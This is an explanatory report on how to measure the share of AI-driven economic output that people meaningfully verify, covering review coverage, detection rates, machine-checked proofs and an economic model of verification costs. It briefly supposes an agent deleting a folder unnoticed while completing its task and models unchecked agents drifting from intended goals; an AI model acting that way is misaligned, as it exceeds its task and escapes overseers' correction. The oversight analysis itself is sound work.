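# Measuring how much AI-driven economic activity is verified by humans

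## What the share measures and how to count it

The human-verified share of AI-driven economic activity is the proportion of AI systems' work that people have checked well enough to catch a serious error. The work includes code, financial analysis, replies to customers, decisions on loans and job applications, and mathematical proofs. No statistical office or international body publishes the figure. Surveys, company reports and experiments cover parts of it, but they use different units and different definitions of a check.

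Interest in the verified share comes partly from economics. Murray's article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, *Seeing real value from AI*, summarises a model by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu in which AI makes work cheap to produce but judging it stays expensive. Firms under competitive pressure release the work unchecked, and users treat it as reliable. Catalini compares the result to technical debt, the software term for shortcuts that create more work later. The model defines an affordable-to-check share (s_v), which covers tasks that are both worth automating and affordable for a human to verify. Unlike the verified share, it counts tasks that people could afford to check but did not.

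The share is also useful for AI safety research. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a study of the use of AI to develop AI, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) define an oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. They report that little data exists on how often errors that AI introduces into this research escape human review. They ask companies to start collecting such data and governments to develop systems for reporting it confidentially.

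The verified share can fall while the oversight gap narrows. If a company's reviewers covered 40% of its AI-driven output last year and 30% this year, the gap may still have narrowed because the AI system makes fewer errors or because less depends on each decision. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that measures of this kind lag behind events and have no clear threshold at which a company should stop automating, and the objection also applies to the verified share. A fall in the share shows that people checked a smaller proportion of the output, but someone still has to decide how much checking the work required.

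### Which output to count

AI-driven output means goods, services, decisions or documents whose content an AI system mainly produced. A report that a person wrote and an AI system corrected for spelling falls outside it. So does a good deal of ordinary automation. The UK's data protection regulator draws a helpful line in draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. A shop decides which payment cards it takes, and its system then accepts or rejects cards by that rule; a person made the decision. A lettings platform whose system weighs an applicant's payment behaviour, past ratings and letting history, and then refuses the lease, has let the system make a judgement. (The guidance remains a draft. The Information Commission, the ICO's successor, still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming in *AdTech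 3.0* (2026), a report of 13 November.)

The word "mainly" makes borderline cases hard to classify, and one kind of borderline case biases the result. Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 documents and people review 300 of them, rewriting 100 so heavily that the text is now mostly theirs. If the statistician classifies the finished documents, those 100 drop out of the count, and coverage is 200 out of 900, or 22%. If the statistician classifies each document when the AI system hands it over, coverage is 300 out of 1,000, or 30%. Classifying at handover avoids the bias because it keeps the documents that people examined most closely in the count.

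AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, using tools and acting with little instruction. They make the unit of output harder to define, because one request can lead to hundreds of actions, such as database queries, file edits and messages to other agents. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes an agent as a model inside a "harness", the surrounding software that gives it tools, memory and permissions, working in an environment it can change, under authority that a person or institution has delegated. Zhu and Cai reviewed the evidence up to August 2026 and found that developers had documented the growth in what agents can reach and operate more convincingly than they had documented independent verification of the results.

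### When a check is meaningful

A nominal check is a recorded approval that gives no assurance that the person examined the work. For example, the ICO describes hiring processes in which a manager weighs a successful candidate's score, profile and responses, but rejects another with a click because an automated system gave that candidate a low score. A log would record both as human decisions.

Meaningful human verification is a check by a person who has the knowledge, information, time and authority to find a serious error and reject the work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how control over AI could fail, argues for similar conditions. Reviewers need usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, the right to intervene and a way to change the result. Without these, their approval is mostly a formality. Having plenty of one condition cannot make up for lacking another,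 because each guards against a different failure. For example, an expert with a week to spare but no access to the underlying data cannot tell whether the data are wrong.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, says a reviewer should know enough to do the task unaided. It recommends testing this periodically by planting faults and counting how many the reviewer finds. It also recommends scheduled practice without the machine, since people lose skills they no longer use. It says the reviewer should have the evidence, its origin and the machine's uncertainty in front of them when making the decision. California's privacy rules, as the National Law Review summarises them, go a little further and require a person to analyse the system's output together with any other information relevant to the decision. A reviewer who reads only the AI system's summary would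 not meet this requirement.

Whether a reviewer has enough time can be calculated. A reviewer who has to clear 200 items in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. If a competent reading takes 12 minutes, that reviewer can properly check only 40, and at least 160 of the day's approvals are nominal or close to it, however they are logged. Finally, authority has a formal side and a practical side. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as requiring that the human be able to override the system, not merely be present. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that overriding should not harm the reviewer's career. An employee whose bonus depends on throughput may have the right to reject work but a financial reason not to.

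A person can meet all four conditions and still not check the AI's work. Sterz and colleagues, quoted in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), therefore include self-control and fitting intentions among the requirements for effective oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists willingness alongside authority and skill. An outsider can't determine these states of mind from an organisation chart. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* makes a related criticism of the European standard, which is that a regulator can verify a capacity to override no better than a client can.

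*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes testing whether reviewers are checking by comparing how often they overrule the machine with how often the machine is known to be wrong. If a system errs in 5% of cases and a reviewer catches half of the errors, the reviewer should reject about 25 of 1,000 cases, and the chance of rejecting none is far below one in a billion. Approving every case is therefore strong evidence that nobody was checking. A plausible rejection rate doesn't show that somebody was, though, because a reviewer who rejected every fortieth case without reading it would also reject 25.

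### Where in the work a person can look

People can check the goal of AI-driven work, the plan, each action, the finished work, a sample of it, or the process that produces it. When people disagree about whether a human "oversees" a system, they often have different checks in mind.

Setting the goal is the lightest form of human involvement. When Anthropic's agents wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the human instructions included remarks such as "Push Mazur to be done soon", according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Such an instruction steers the work but does not catch errors in it. The British regulator also does not accept the design of a system as human involvement in the system's decisions, because the design precedes any particular case. However, people can catch errors in the goal itself only at this stage, because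 a tool that compares the work with the goal will not detect that the goal permits a harm or omits a case.

A plan gives the reviewer something more specific to judge, and rejecting it at that stage wastes little work. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes checkpoints at which a program pauses until a person grants permission or clarifies the task. However, an agent may depart from an approved plan when it meets something unexpected, and the approval doesn't cover those departures.

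Requiring a person to approve each action can be the strictest form of oversight for short tasks with grave consequences. For an agent that works through a long task, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls this "impossible by construction", and people who have too many actions to approve begin to rubber-stamp them. The usual alternative is for a person to define in advance a range of reversible actions the agent may take alone, watch the system as it runs, and keep the power to stop it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that attentive supervision of this kind can be better oversight than a compulsory click on every decision. But the person must actually be able to stop the system, and Zhu and Cai warn against treating the presence of a takeover button as proof of control.

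The most familiar form of verification is review of the finished work, as when an editor reads an article or an engineer reads code before it goes live. For decisions about people, the British draft requires review before the decision takes effect, while the reviewer can still change it. Reviewing only the finished work can miss some of what an agent did, because agents affect the world before they finish. For example, an agent might delete a folder while producing a correct spreadsheet, and the spreadsheet would not show the deletion.

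The sources disagree about sampling. The British draft says spot checks are not enough, because decisions outside the sample have had no human involvement. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* says that, at high volume, auditing a sample of well-bounded work catches more errors than asking people to approve everything. Both positions are sound, for different purposes. If an AI system refuses someone's benefit claim, reviewing other people's claims doesn't help that person, but it does help a manager estimate how reliable the system is. If a fully reliable reviewer examines 300 randomly chosen items and finds no errors, the manager can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. If the reviewer catches only half of all errors, the limit rises to about 2%. Neither result protects against rare disasters. If one item in 10,000 contains a catastrophic error, a sample of 300 will miss the problem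 97% of the time.

Checking the process means examining tests, permissions and past failures without reading any of the outputs. This can improve everything the process makes, but it doesn't mean that a person has reviewed any individual item. A workable statistic therefore counts an item as reviewed only if a person examined it before anyone relied on it. Samples and process audits should be reported alongside the share, as evidence about the quality of the unreviewed items.

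### A proof that only a computer has read

This rule is hard to apply to formal mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that encodes the prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI system. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that the release included a four-page note but no paper. The proof exists only as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

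*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that a program checked the proof's 1,468,418 declarations (its separate definitions and results) in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 47,000 hours, or 24 working years, to read the proof once.

A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on four grounds. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code exactly matched the vetted statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

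Human judgement was concentrated in the statement and the checkers. The statement is a short definition in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Under it, every zero of the zeta function, other than the negative even numbers and the point 1, has real part one half. Any specialist can read that definition. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, shows why somebody must. Its example is a line of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the line as a well-formed statement but would reject any attempted proof of it, so this particular mistake would be noticed.

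A true statement that differs from the advertised one is more dangerous, because its proof will pass. Of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, the Xena blog counted around 38 whose code does not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily have assumed so. Checking the statement can also become a large job. The company Axiom has used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem. The essential definitions alone run to about 5,600 lines, and the blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the relevant ones carefully.

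Lean has had a bug in its logic-checking core, which is one reason to use several checkers. Two of them have been formally proved, taking set theory as given, never to accept an invalid argument. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model found the proof being checked. The verdict comes from programs that return the same answer to anyone who runs them, so the shared company is not the serious weakness it would be if the verdict depended on an AI system's opinion.

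The share of this work that people verified depends on the unit. By theorem, it is one out of one, because experts examined the statement of the Riemann hypothesis. By line, it is a handful in 17 million, and by module (a file of Lean code), it is practically none of 175,187. The definition of the verified share adds a further difficulty, because it concerns errors that a person would catch. No person would have caught a false step at line nine million, though the checkers would have, and more dependably than a referee reading a paper of ordinary length.

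It makes sense to list output separately when a machine has checked it against a statement that people have checked. Counting it as human-verified would credit people with reading they never did, while counting it as unverified would put a machine-checked proof, one of the most reliable documents in mathematics, in the same category as a chatbot reply nobody has read. Programmers have long accepted a similar arrangement. They write in a readable language, a program called a compiler translates it into machine code, and hardly anyone inspects the result.

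The separate entry will stay small outside mathematics and some kinds of software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* stresses that a formal proof is only as good as its specification. Automatic analysers miss errors that can be recognised only by knowing what somebody intended, such as a wrong business rule. A market forecast or a hiring decision has no formal statement to check it against, so a human still has to check the content.

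### The two ratios

Let each item of AI-driven output have a weight w, which may be 1 for every item, or its price, or some measure of the harm it could do. Let r equal 1 if a person reviewed the item and 0 if nobody did. Let d be the detection rate, the probability that the review catches a serious error when one is present. Then, summing over all items:

Review coverage = Σ (w × r) / Σ w

Verified share = Σ (w × r × d) / Σ w

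Since d cannot exceed 1, the verified share cannot exceed review coverage. Items that get only a nominal check have r = 1 and d close to 0, so they raise coverage but barely change the verified share.

Weighting outputs by value instead of counting them equally can reverse which of two review plans has the higher verified share. Suppose a firm's AI systems produce 1,000 outputs in a month, of which 900 are worth $10 each, 90 are worth $100 each and 10 are worth $5,000 each. Under plan A, reviewers check all of the $5,000 outputs and half of the $100 outputs, which is 5.5% of outputs but about 80% of their total value. Under plan B, they check only the $10 outputs, which is 90% of outputs but about 13% of the value.

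| | Number | Total value | Reviewed, plan A | Reviewed, plan B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 items | 900 | $9,000 | 0 | 900 |
| $100 items | 90 | $9,000 | 45 | 0 |
| $5,000 items | 10 | $50,000 | 10 | 0 |
| All items | 1,000 | $68,000 | 55 | 900 |
| Coverage by count | | | 5.5% | 90% |
| Coverage by value | | | 80% | 13% |

Plan A covers $54,500 of the $68,000. If its reviewers catch half of all serious errors (d = 0.5), the verified share is 40% by value. At the same detection rate, Plan B's verified share is under 7% by value but 45% by count. Counting outputs, a company could truthfully report that people review 90% of its AI systems' work and a competitor could report 5.5%, even though the competitor's reviewers covered six times as much of the value.

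The detection rate d has to be applied item by item, because expensive work is often harder to check. If reviewers under plan A catch 20% of serious errors in the $5,000 items and 90% in the $100 items, the verified share by value is $14,050 out of $68,000, or 21%. Multiplying the average detection rate over the 55 reviews, 77%, by the coverage of 80% would give 62%. This is about three times the correct share, because most of the reviews are of the easier $100 items, while most of the value is in the $5,000 items.

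Review logs can in principle supply r, but measuring d takes an experiment with known errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring d separately for each class of fault, because a reviewer may do well on one kind and share the AI system's blind spots on another. It also recommends new measurements whenever the model changes. Where nobody has run such an experiment, the honest approach is to report the coverage figure and note that the verified share lies between zero and that figure.

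### Why price is a poor measure of harm

Weighting by price suits economists because they use prices to add unlike things together. But price measures what a buyer pays for an output, and the damage from a bad one often falls on somebody else. Many of the decisions that matter most have no price. The British draft's examples of significant automated decisions include freezing a bank account and assessing entitlement to a social security benefit. No one buys these decisions, so they count for nothing in a value-weighted share. Even when something has a price, as a food ration does, the price can be a very poor guide to the harm that refusing it could do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* discusses a ration shop in India's Aadhaar identity system that denied a person food, with no identifiable official effectively responsible.

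A single item can make the share by value misleading. Suppose that one of the 900 cheap outputs in the firm above is a small change to the code that controls customers' logins, and that a serious error in it would cost $500,000. For every other item, assume the possible harm equals the price. Plan A still covers 80% of the output by value, but it covers only $54,500 of the $567,990 in possible harm, which is under 10%.

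Prices also fall as AI improves. When AI produces software for $10 that used to cost $1,000, the software's weight in a value-weighted share falls a hundredfold, but the consequences of its failure do not shrink. The share therefore gives the least weight to the work that AI has made cheapest and most plentiful.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* ranks software security actions differently, by how severe the harm would be if an action is wrong, how quickly someone could undo it, how long a competent review takes compared with the time available, whether an independent test exists, and whether an attacker could influence the inputs. Sorting duplicate alerts scores low enough to run without approval. Code that handles logins or encryption requires a person's review, however short it is. Reversibility carries the most weight because an error does less harm if someone can undo it.

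Weighting by harm also has a weakness, because someone has to estimate the weights before anything has gone wrong. The paper leaves the thresholds to an accountable owner inside the organisation, who may have an interest in setting them low. A firm could raise its verified share by labelling its riskiest outputs harmless, without checking anything more. A single harm-weighted total is therefore less trustworthy than three simpler figures: coverage by count, coverage by value, and coverage within a class of high-consequence decisions that an outsider has defined.

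### Counting chains of agents once

Agents increasingly work for other agents, and each handover looks like an output. Suppose one company's agent collects data and sells the file for $40. A second company's agent turns it into an analysis and charges $70. A third company's agent writes the final report, for which a client pays $100. The three prices add up to $210 of AI-driven output, but the client bought only $100 worth. If a person reads only the final report, coverage is $100 out of $210, or 48%. If one company had run all three agents, the same work and the same check would have produced one $100 sale and coverage of 100%.

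National accountants deal with this by counting value added, which is what each stage contributes beyond what it bought. The three stages then have weights of $40, $30 and $30, which correctly sum to $100. Coverage is 100% if the reader of the final report traced the figures back through the analysis to the data file, but only 30% if they read just the prose, because they then reviewed only the last stage. Measuring coverage therefore requires a record of what the reader opened, which can't be determined from prices.

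Counting by number has a similar problem within a single company. Luo and Leon-Garcia represent an application as a network of agents, tools, data sources and human checkpoints, and they want rules to govern the intermediate steps (a call to a tool, a task passed to another agent) as well as the final result. This is reasonable for safety, but it complicates counting, because one customer request may leave 200 entries in a log. If a person approves only the final answer, coverage is 100% by request and 0.5% by log entry.

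Reviews can also be double-counted. If three managers sign the same document, they have reviewed one document, and r stays at 1. Their detection rates cannot be added together either. Two reviewers who each independently catch half of all serious errors will together catch 75%, because the second finds half of what the first missed. If the second reviewer sees and trusts the first one's approval, the pair may catch little more than the first would alone. A log that gives each final output one identifier and links the agents' steps and the people's reviews to it would let a statistician count the document once.

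## An economic model of how much AI work people can afford to check

Whether a firm checks its AI systems' work depends partly on what a check costs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models that cost and compares it with the falling cost of automation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI systems that can work with broad autonomy across many tasks. The paper came out in February 2026, and in June a press release from MIT Sloan, where Catalini works, still described it as a working paper (*In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?*, 2026).

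The model predicts automation from whether someone can measure a task's result, while economists have often predicted it from whether the task is routine. Wu (2026), in *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, a set of slides for a public meeting in California, states the rule as "If it can be measured, it can be industrialized". Once developers can score the result of a task, they can train an AI system to score well on it, however much education the task used to require.

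### The two costs

The model places every task in the economy on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives each task, labelled i, two costs. The first is the cost to automate it:

c_A(i) = H_i / (K_C × (A + K_IP))

H_i is the task's difficulty, which the paper calls information entropy. It is high when the right answer depends on many things that are expensive to measure, as in business strategy. K_C is the stock of computing power. A is public knowledge, such as published research, and K_IP is the private knowledge that firms hold, such as their records of unusual cases. Doubling the computing power halves the cost of automating every task.

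The second is the cost for a person to verify the result:

c_H(i) = w(S_nm) × t_fb(i) / S_nm

S_nm is the checker's experience ("nm" stands for "non-measurable"), and w(S_nm) is the wage that someone with that experience earns. The feedback delay, t_fb(i), is the time until it becomes clear whether the work was right. It is milliseconds for code that fails to compile and years for an investment in a start-up. Experience effectively shortens the delay because an expert can often foresee how the work will turn out.

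This formula counts the whole delay as a cost, including time when nobody is checking anything. Suppose a reviewer earns $100 an hour and has an experience score of 4. If an error would take two hours to come to light, the check costs $50. If it would take a year, or 8,760 hours, the check costs $219,000. No firm pays a reviewer to wait for a year, but the authors reason that whoever approves the work remains responsible for it until the outcome is clear. The cost is therefore partly an insurance premium, which makes it a poor guide to whether a person could find an error now. An engineer might need only a week to find a design fault that would make a bridge fail after 30 years.

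Hiring a more experienced checker doesn't necessarily make the check cheaper. The model includes a case where wages rise faster than experience, in proportion to S_nm raised to a power ζ greater than 1. If ζ is 1.5, an expert with four times the experience takes a quarter of the time but earns eight times the wage, so the check costs twice as much.

### Four zones of work

In the model, it pays to automate a task when c_A(i) is below the wage w. A human check is affordable when c_H(i) is below B, the verification budget, which is the most that anyone would pay to make sure the work is right. Four quantities follow:

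m_A = the share of tasks with c_A(i) < w

m_H = the share of tasks with c_H(i) < B

s_v = the share of tasks that meet both conditions

Δm = m_A − m_H

The authors write the first three as integrals, but each integral is a proportion because the tasks fill a scale from 0 to 1. They call Δm the "measurability gap" and s_v, the share people can afford to check, the "verifiable share".

In a simplified version of the model, tasks are numbered by difficulty and c_A(i) = i / K_C. Then m_A equals w × K_C until it reaches 1. If the wage w is 1 and computing power K_C is 0.6, AI can profitably take over 60% of tasks, and increasing computing power by two thirds brings that to 100%. m_H is harder to increase because it depends on experience, wages, feedback delays and budgets, so the authors expect the gap to widen.

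The two conditions divide work into four zones. In two of the authors' examples, mathematical proofs are easy to check, but auditing every line of a huge AI-written codebase is too expensive. A haircut is hard to automate but easy to judge. Choosing which start-up to fund is also hard to automate, and it may take ten years to learn whether the choice was good. The table gives the size of each zone in two invented economies.

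| | Worth automating? | Affordable to check? | Economy 1 | Economy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial zone (s_v) | Yes | Yes | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Runaway risk zone | Yes | No | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Human artisan zone | No | Yes | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Pure tacit zone | No | No | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| m_A | | | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| m_H | | | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Gap, m_A − m_H | | | 0.1 | 0 |

In both economies, people can afford to check half of the automated work (0.3 out of 0.6). But the gap falls from 0.1 in the first economy to zero in the second, because people in the second can afford to check more of the work they still do themselves. A gap of zero therefore doesn't mean that people can afford to check what AI produces. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can be negative, and say that the size of the runaway risk zone, m_A − s_v, drives the danger.

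### The cost of unchecked work

Firms in the model release unchecked work from the runaway risk zone partly because much of the damage from errors falls on other people. The authors call the resulting harm a "Trojan Horse" externality, an externality being a cost that falls on people outside the transaction:

X_A = (1 − τ) × (1 − s_v) × L_a

L_a is the amount of work that agents do. Alignment, τ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely that work follows what people intended. If alignment is perfect (τ = 1), the harm is zero.

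In Economy 1, agents do 0.6 of all tasks, but 1 − s_v is 0.7 because it includes the 0.4 that nobody has automated. With 100 units of agents' work and an alignment of 0.9, the formula gives a harm of 7 units. Dividing s_v by m_A first, to get the share of automated work that people can afford to check, gives 5 units. The paper says that readers should interpret s_v in this formula as "conditional on deployment", which is the second calculation. The two calculations agree only when AI has taken over every task, since m_A is then 1. In Economy 1, s_v is either 0.3 or 0.5, depending on where in the paper it appears.

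The gap causes a larger problem in the equation for alignment:

rate of change of τ = (1 − τ) × T_nm − τ × η × Δm₊

Alignment settles at T_nm / (T_nm + η × Δm₊). Here T_nm is the share of human time that goes into steering and checking AI, η sets how fast unchecked agents drift from what people intended, and Δm₊ is the gap, or zero if the gap is negative. If T_nm is 0.1 and η is 1, alignment settles at 0.5 in Economy 1 and at 1 in Economy 2, where the gap is zero. The model therefore predicts no harm in Economy 2, even though half of the automated work there is too expensive to check. Replacing the gap with the size of the runaway risk zone would give an alignment of 0.25 in both economies.

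The authors defend the gap as a convenient gauge because, in the conditions they consider realistic, automation grows faster than affordable checking, so the gap and the risk zone grow together. That may be right, but it assumes what a statistic would need to measure. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) defines a similar gap for financial institutions, between the verification that their delegation to agents requires and the capacity they have kept to do it. This gap also has a floor of zero, but haircuts can't offset unchecked loans in it because it compares need with capacity.

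### Why s_v is not the verified share

The affordable-to-check share, s_v, is a share of all tasks, while the verified share is a share of AI-driven output, so s_v can rise even when nobody checks more than before. Suppose AI in Economy 1 advances until it can do every task, while the tasks that people can afford to check stay the same. Then m_A rises from 0.6 to 1 and s_v from 0.3 to 0.5, but people can still afford to check only half of the automated work. More computing power can never reduce s_v if the human side of the model stays fixed.

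Firms may also check much less work than they can afford to. Suppose firms in Economy 1 check only a third of the automated work they could afford to check, and their reviewers catch half of all serious errors. If every task produces the same amount of output, review coverage is 0.1 out of 0.6, or 17%, and the verified share is about 8%. A headline writer could defensibly report 30%, 50%, 17% or 8% as the share of AI work that humans can verify or do verify.

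The definition also omits volume, even though the paper's main argument is that human checking capacity is scarce. Suppose ten reviewers can each read 40 reports properly in a day. If the firm's agents go from writing 400 reports a day to 4,000, review coverage falls from 100% to 10%. But c_H is the cost of one check, which stays the same unless the shortage of reviewers pushes up their wage, so the task remains affordable to check and s_v doesn't change. In their discussion, Catalini and colleagues expect firms to resort to sampling, and they write that the growing volume of agents' work will force the verifiable share to zero. That is a plausible prediction about review coverage, but it doesn't follow from their definition of s_v.

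Later, in its advice to companies, the paper uses s_v for a third quantity, "the share of agentic work that is meaningfully checked". This is close to the verified share and is the figure a company would want. But a company can't calculate it from the model's equations, because they contain no record of checks and no detection rate.

### Why the authors expect human checking to shrink

The paper gives two reasons why people's ability to check AI may not keep up. The first is the "missing junior loop": people learn to check work by first doing it, and AI is taking over the tasks on which beginners learn. In the simplified model, experience changes at this rate:

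rate of change of S_nm = T_m + T_sim − d × S_nm

T_m is the share of human time spent on ordinary measurable work, T_sim is the share spent on practice or simulation, and d is the rate at which experience is lost. Experience settles at (T_m + T_sim) / d. If T_m is 0.4, T_sim is 0.1 and d is 10% a year, experience settles at 5. If automation cuts T_m to 0.1, experience eventually falls to 2. At a constant wage, a check that used to cost $100 would cost about $161 after ten years and $250 in the long run. To prevent this, society would have to raise practice time from 0.1 to 0.4, replacing all of the lost work.

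The authors hope that AI can supply much of this practice, for example with simulated cases and coaching. But they think simulation can bring people only up to the frontier of knowledge, not past it, because AI could also learn any task that a computer can simulate perfectly.

The calculation above holds the wage constant, as the authors' core model does. If wages rise faster than experience, as the authors suggest elsewhere, the result reverses. With ζ at 1.5, a fall in experience from 5 to 2 would make checks 37% cheaper. The paper uses S_nm both in this wage claim and in its claim that losing experience makes checks more expensive. The two are compatible if S_nm means one person's experience in the wage claim and the whole economy's stock in the other, since a general shortage of experts would push up what each of them can charge.

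The evidence for a missing junior loop is mixed. Catalini and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated where firms used AI mainly to replace work, while employment held steady or grew where AI mainly assisted people. However, *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), which studies which tasks involve doing work and which involve judging it, found no effect on employment at entry ages. Its test left out hiring and movement into occupations, so it could have missed an effect there. Neither study measured whether people are getting worse at finding errors, which might take years to show.

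The second reason is the "codifier's curse". When an expert corrects an AI system's answer or marks up its draft contract, the corrections become training data. In the model, the stock of knowledge grows by β × T_nm from this source, where β is the rate at which computer systems capture what experts do. An expert who refuses to take part gains little, because a competitor with similar knowledge can sell it instead. Experts as a group would be better off refusing, but each has a reason to accept the money.

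The extra knowledge enters the formula for c_A and makes more tasks worth automating, so there is more AI work to check. Unlike the loss of junior jobs, this process doesn't make anyone worse at checking, and it can make checking easier. Elsewhere in the paper, the authors say that records of near misses, rejected drafts and the reasons for rejecting them reduce the cost of verification. If such records cut the cost of a check from $100 to $50 and the budget was $60, the task would move from the runaway risk zone to the safe one. The effect of the curse on the risk zone therefore depends on whether the cost of automation or the cost of verification falls faster. The core model can't be used to determine this, because the authors leave out the feedback from checking to automation to keep the mathematics manageable.

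### Does unchecked work add nothing?

The model makes the strong assumption that work in the runaway risk zone adds nothing to output, even if alignment is perfect. Productive capacity for measurable work is T_m + s_v × L_a, so agents' work counts only if people can afford to check it. A correct translation that nobody has reviewed has no value in the model, although its reader may find it useful. Any misaligned part of the unchecked work also uses up resources that could have gone to consumption or investment.

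Suppose an AI system answers 100 customer questions. Each right answer is worth $10, each wrong one does $50 of damage, and 5 answers are wrong. Without checks, the answers are worth $950 − $250 = $700. Paying a person $3 an answer to catch every error would leave $950 − $300 = $650. Checking prevents $250 of damage across 100 answers, so it is worth at most $2.50 an answer, and at $3 it is unaffordable in the model's sense. Under the model's assumption, these answers would be worth nothing, although they are worth $700 unchecked.

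Now suppose that each wrong answer does $5,000 of damage to somebody other than the firm or its customer. Unchecked, the 100 answers have a net value of minus $24,050, and checking them would clearly be worthwhile. But the firm doesn't pay for the damage. Its own calculation still gives $950 without checks and $650 with them, so it skips the checks. The paper is concerned with this case, and here its assumption is, if anything, too generous. It proposes liability rules and compulsory insurance so that the firm would bear the cost of the damage and raise its budget for checks.

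One of the paper's historical examples only partly fits the model. Zillow, an American property company, used a pricing algorithm that overvalued houses until its home-buying business collapsed in 2021. The algorithm's errors built up unnoticed, as the model predicts. But Zillow was buying the houses itself, so it bore much of the loss and had a strong reason to check the algorithm.

In Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey measures the net gain from AI as the time saved in drafting minus the time spent making sure the draft is trustworthy. Unlike the model's all-or-nothing rule, this measure allows a partly checked draft to be worth something. Frey notes that an AI assistant raised productivity in customer support by about 14% on average, where standardised tasks made the output easier to evaluate. Another printing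 of the column, *AI productivity growth will not match the computer revolution*, cites a trial in which experienced programmers working on their own projects were about 19% slower with AI, largely because of time spent prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. Both studies used tools much weaker than today's agents, so the percentages are out of date, but Frey's subtraction still applies.

### Criticism of the model

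The best-known published criticism concerns how the paper was written. In *Import AI 447*, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, praises its ideas but asks whether it is "theory slop". Parts of it felt AI-generated to him, especially the economic theory, which seemed to be more for show than to support the argument. A couple of people he spoke to agreed, though he adds that there is no real way to know. The paper thanks ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, crediting them with "scalable execution" and its human authors with "intent and verification". Farsight's interview with Catalini, *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, jokes that the paper is not as simple as its title promises, but finds its account of the problems remarkably clear.

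The model's weakness is that s_v and S_nm change meaning, which a reader can miss because the algebra around them is correct. Clark doesn't point to a faulty equation. The proofs of the main propositions are short, and most rest on the fact that loosening a condition can't shrink the set of tasks that meet it.

Other researchers question whether checking is the main constraint. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) separates checking an answer from specifying what is wanted. Suppose a new kind of project would take 100 hours by hand, and with AI a person spends 20 hours specifying it and 30 hours checking the result. Perfect automatic checks would save the 30 hours but not the 20, because a test can reject a wrong answer without showing what the right one is. Catalini and colleagues treat automation as safe whenever both of their cost conditions hold, however much work a full specification would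 take. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, an essay from Google DeepMind's institute, emphasise a different threshold, how well agents coordinate with one another.

### Attempts to estimate the quantities

Catalini and colleagues illustrate their model with invented curves and don't estimate m_A, m_H or s_v. Several other studies have scored tasks in ways that come close to estimating them. Most use O*NET, a US government database that lists each occupation's tasks, such as "prepare budgets" or "inspect equipment".

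*The Delegation Divide* (2026) comes closest to measuring m_A. It rates O*NET's 18,796 task statements, covering 923 occupations, by how far people could delegate them to AI agents, and compares its ratings with those of a person who hadn't seen them. But it measures delegability, and m_A depends on whether the agent costs less than a worker. In *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026) warn more generally that existing measures of exposure to AI don't cleanly separate the things they combine.

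*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) offers a partial substitute for a measure of the cost of checking. It used an AI model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, to score 17,951 combinations of occupation and task, partly by how someone could verify the result. The scale runs from code, which either compiles or doesn't, to the outcomes of psychotherapy, on which professionals disagree. The study aimed to find which tasks AI could learn through reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward. A clear test makes a task easier both to learn and to check, so it lowers both costs in the economic model.

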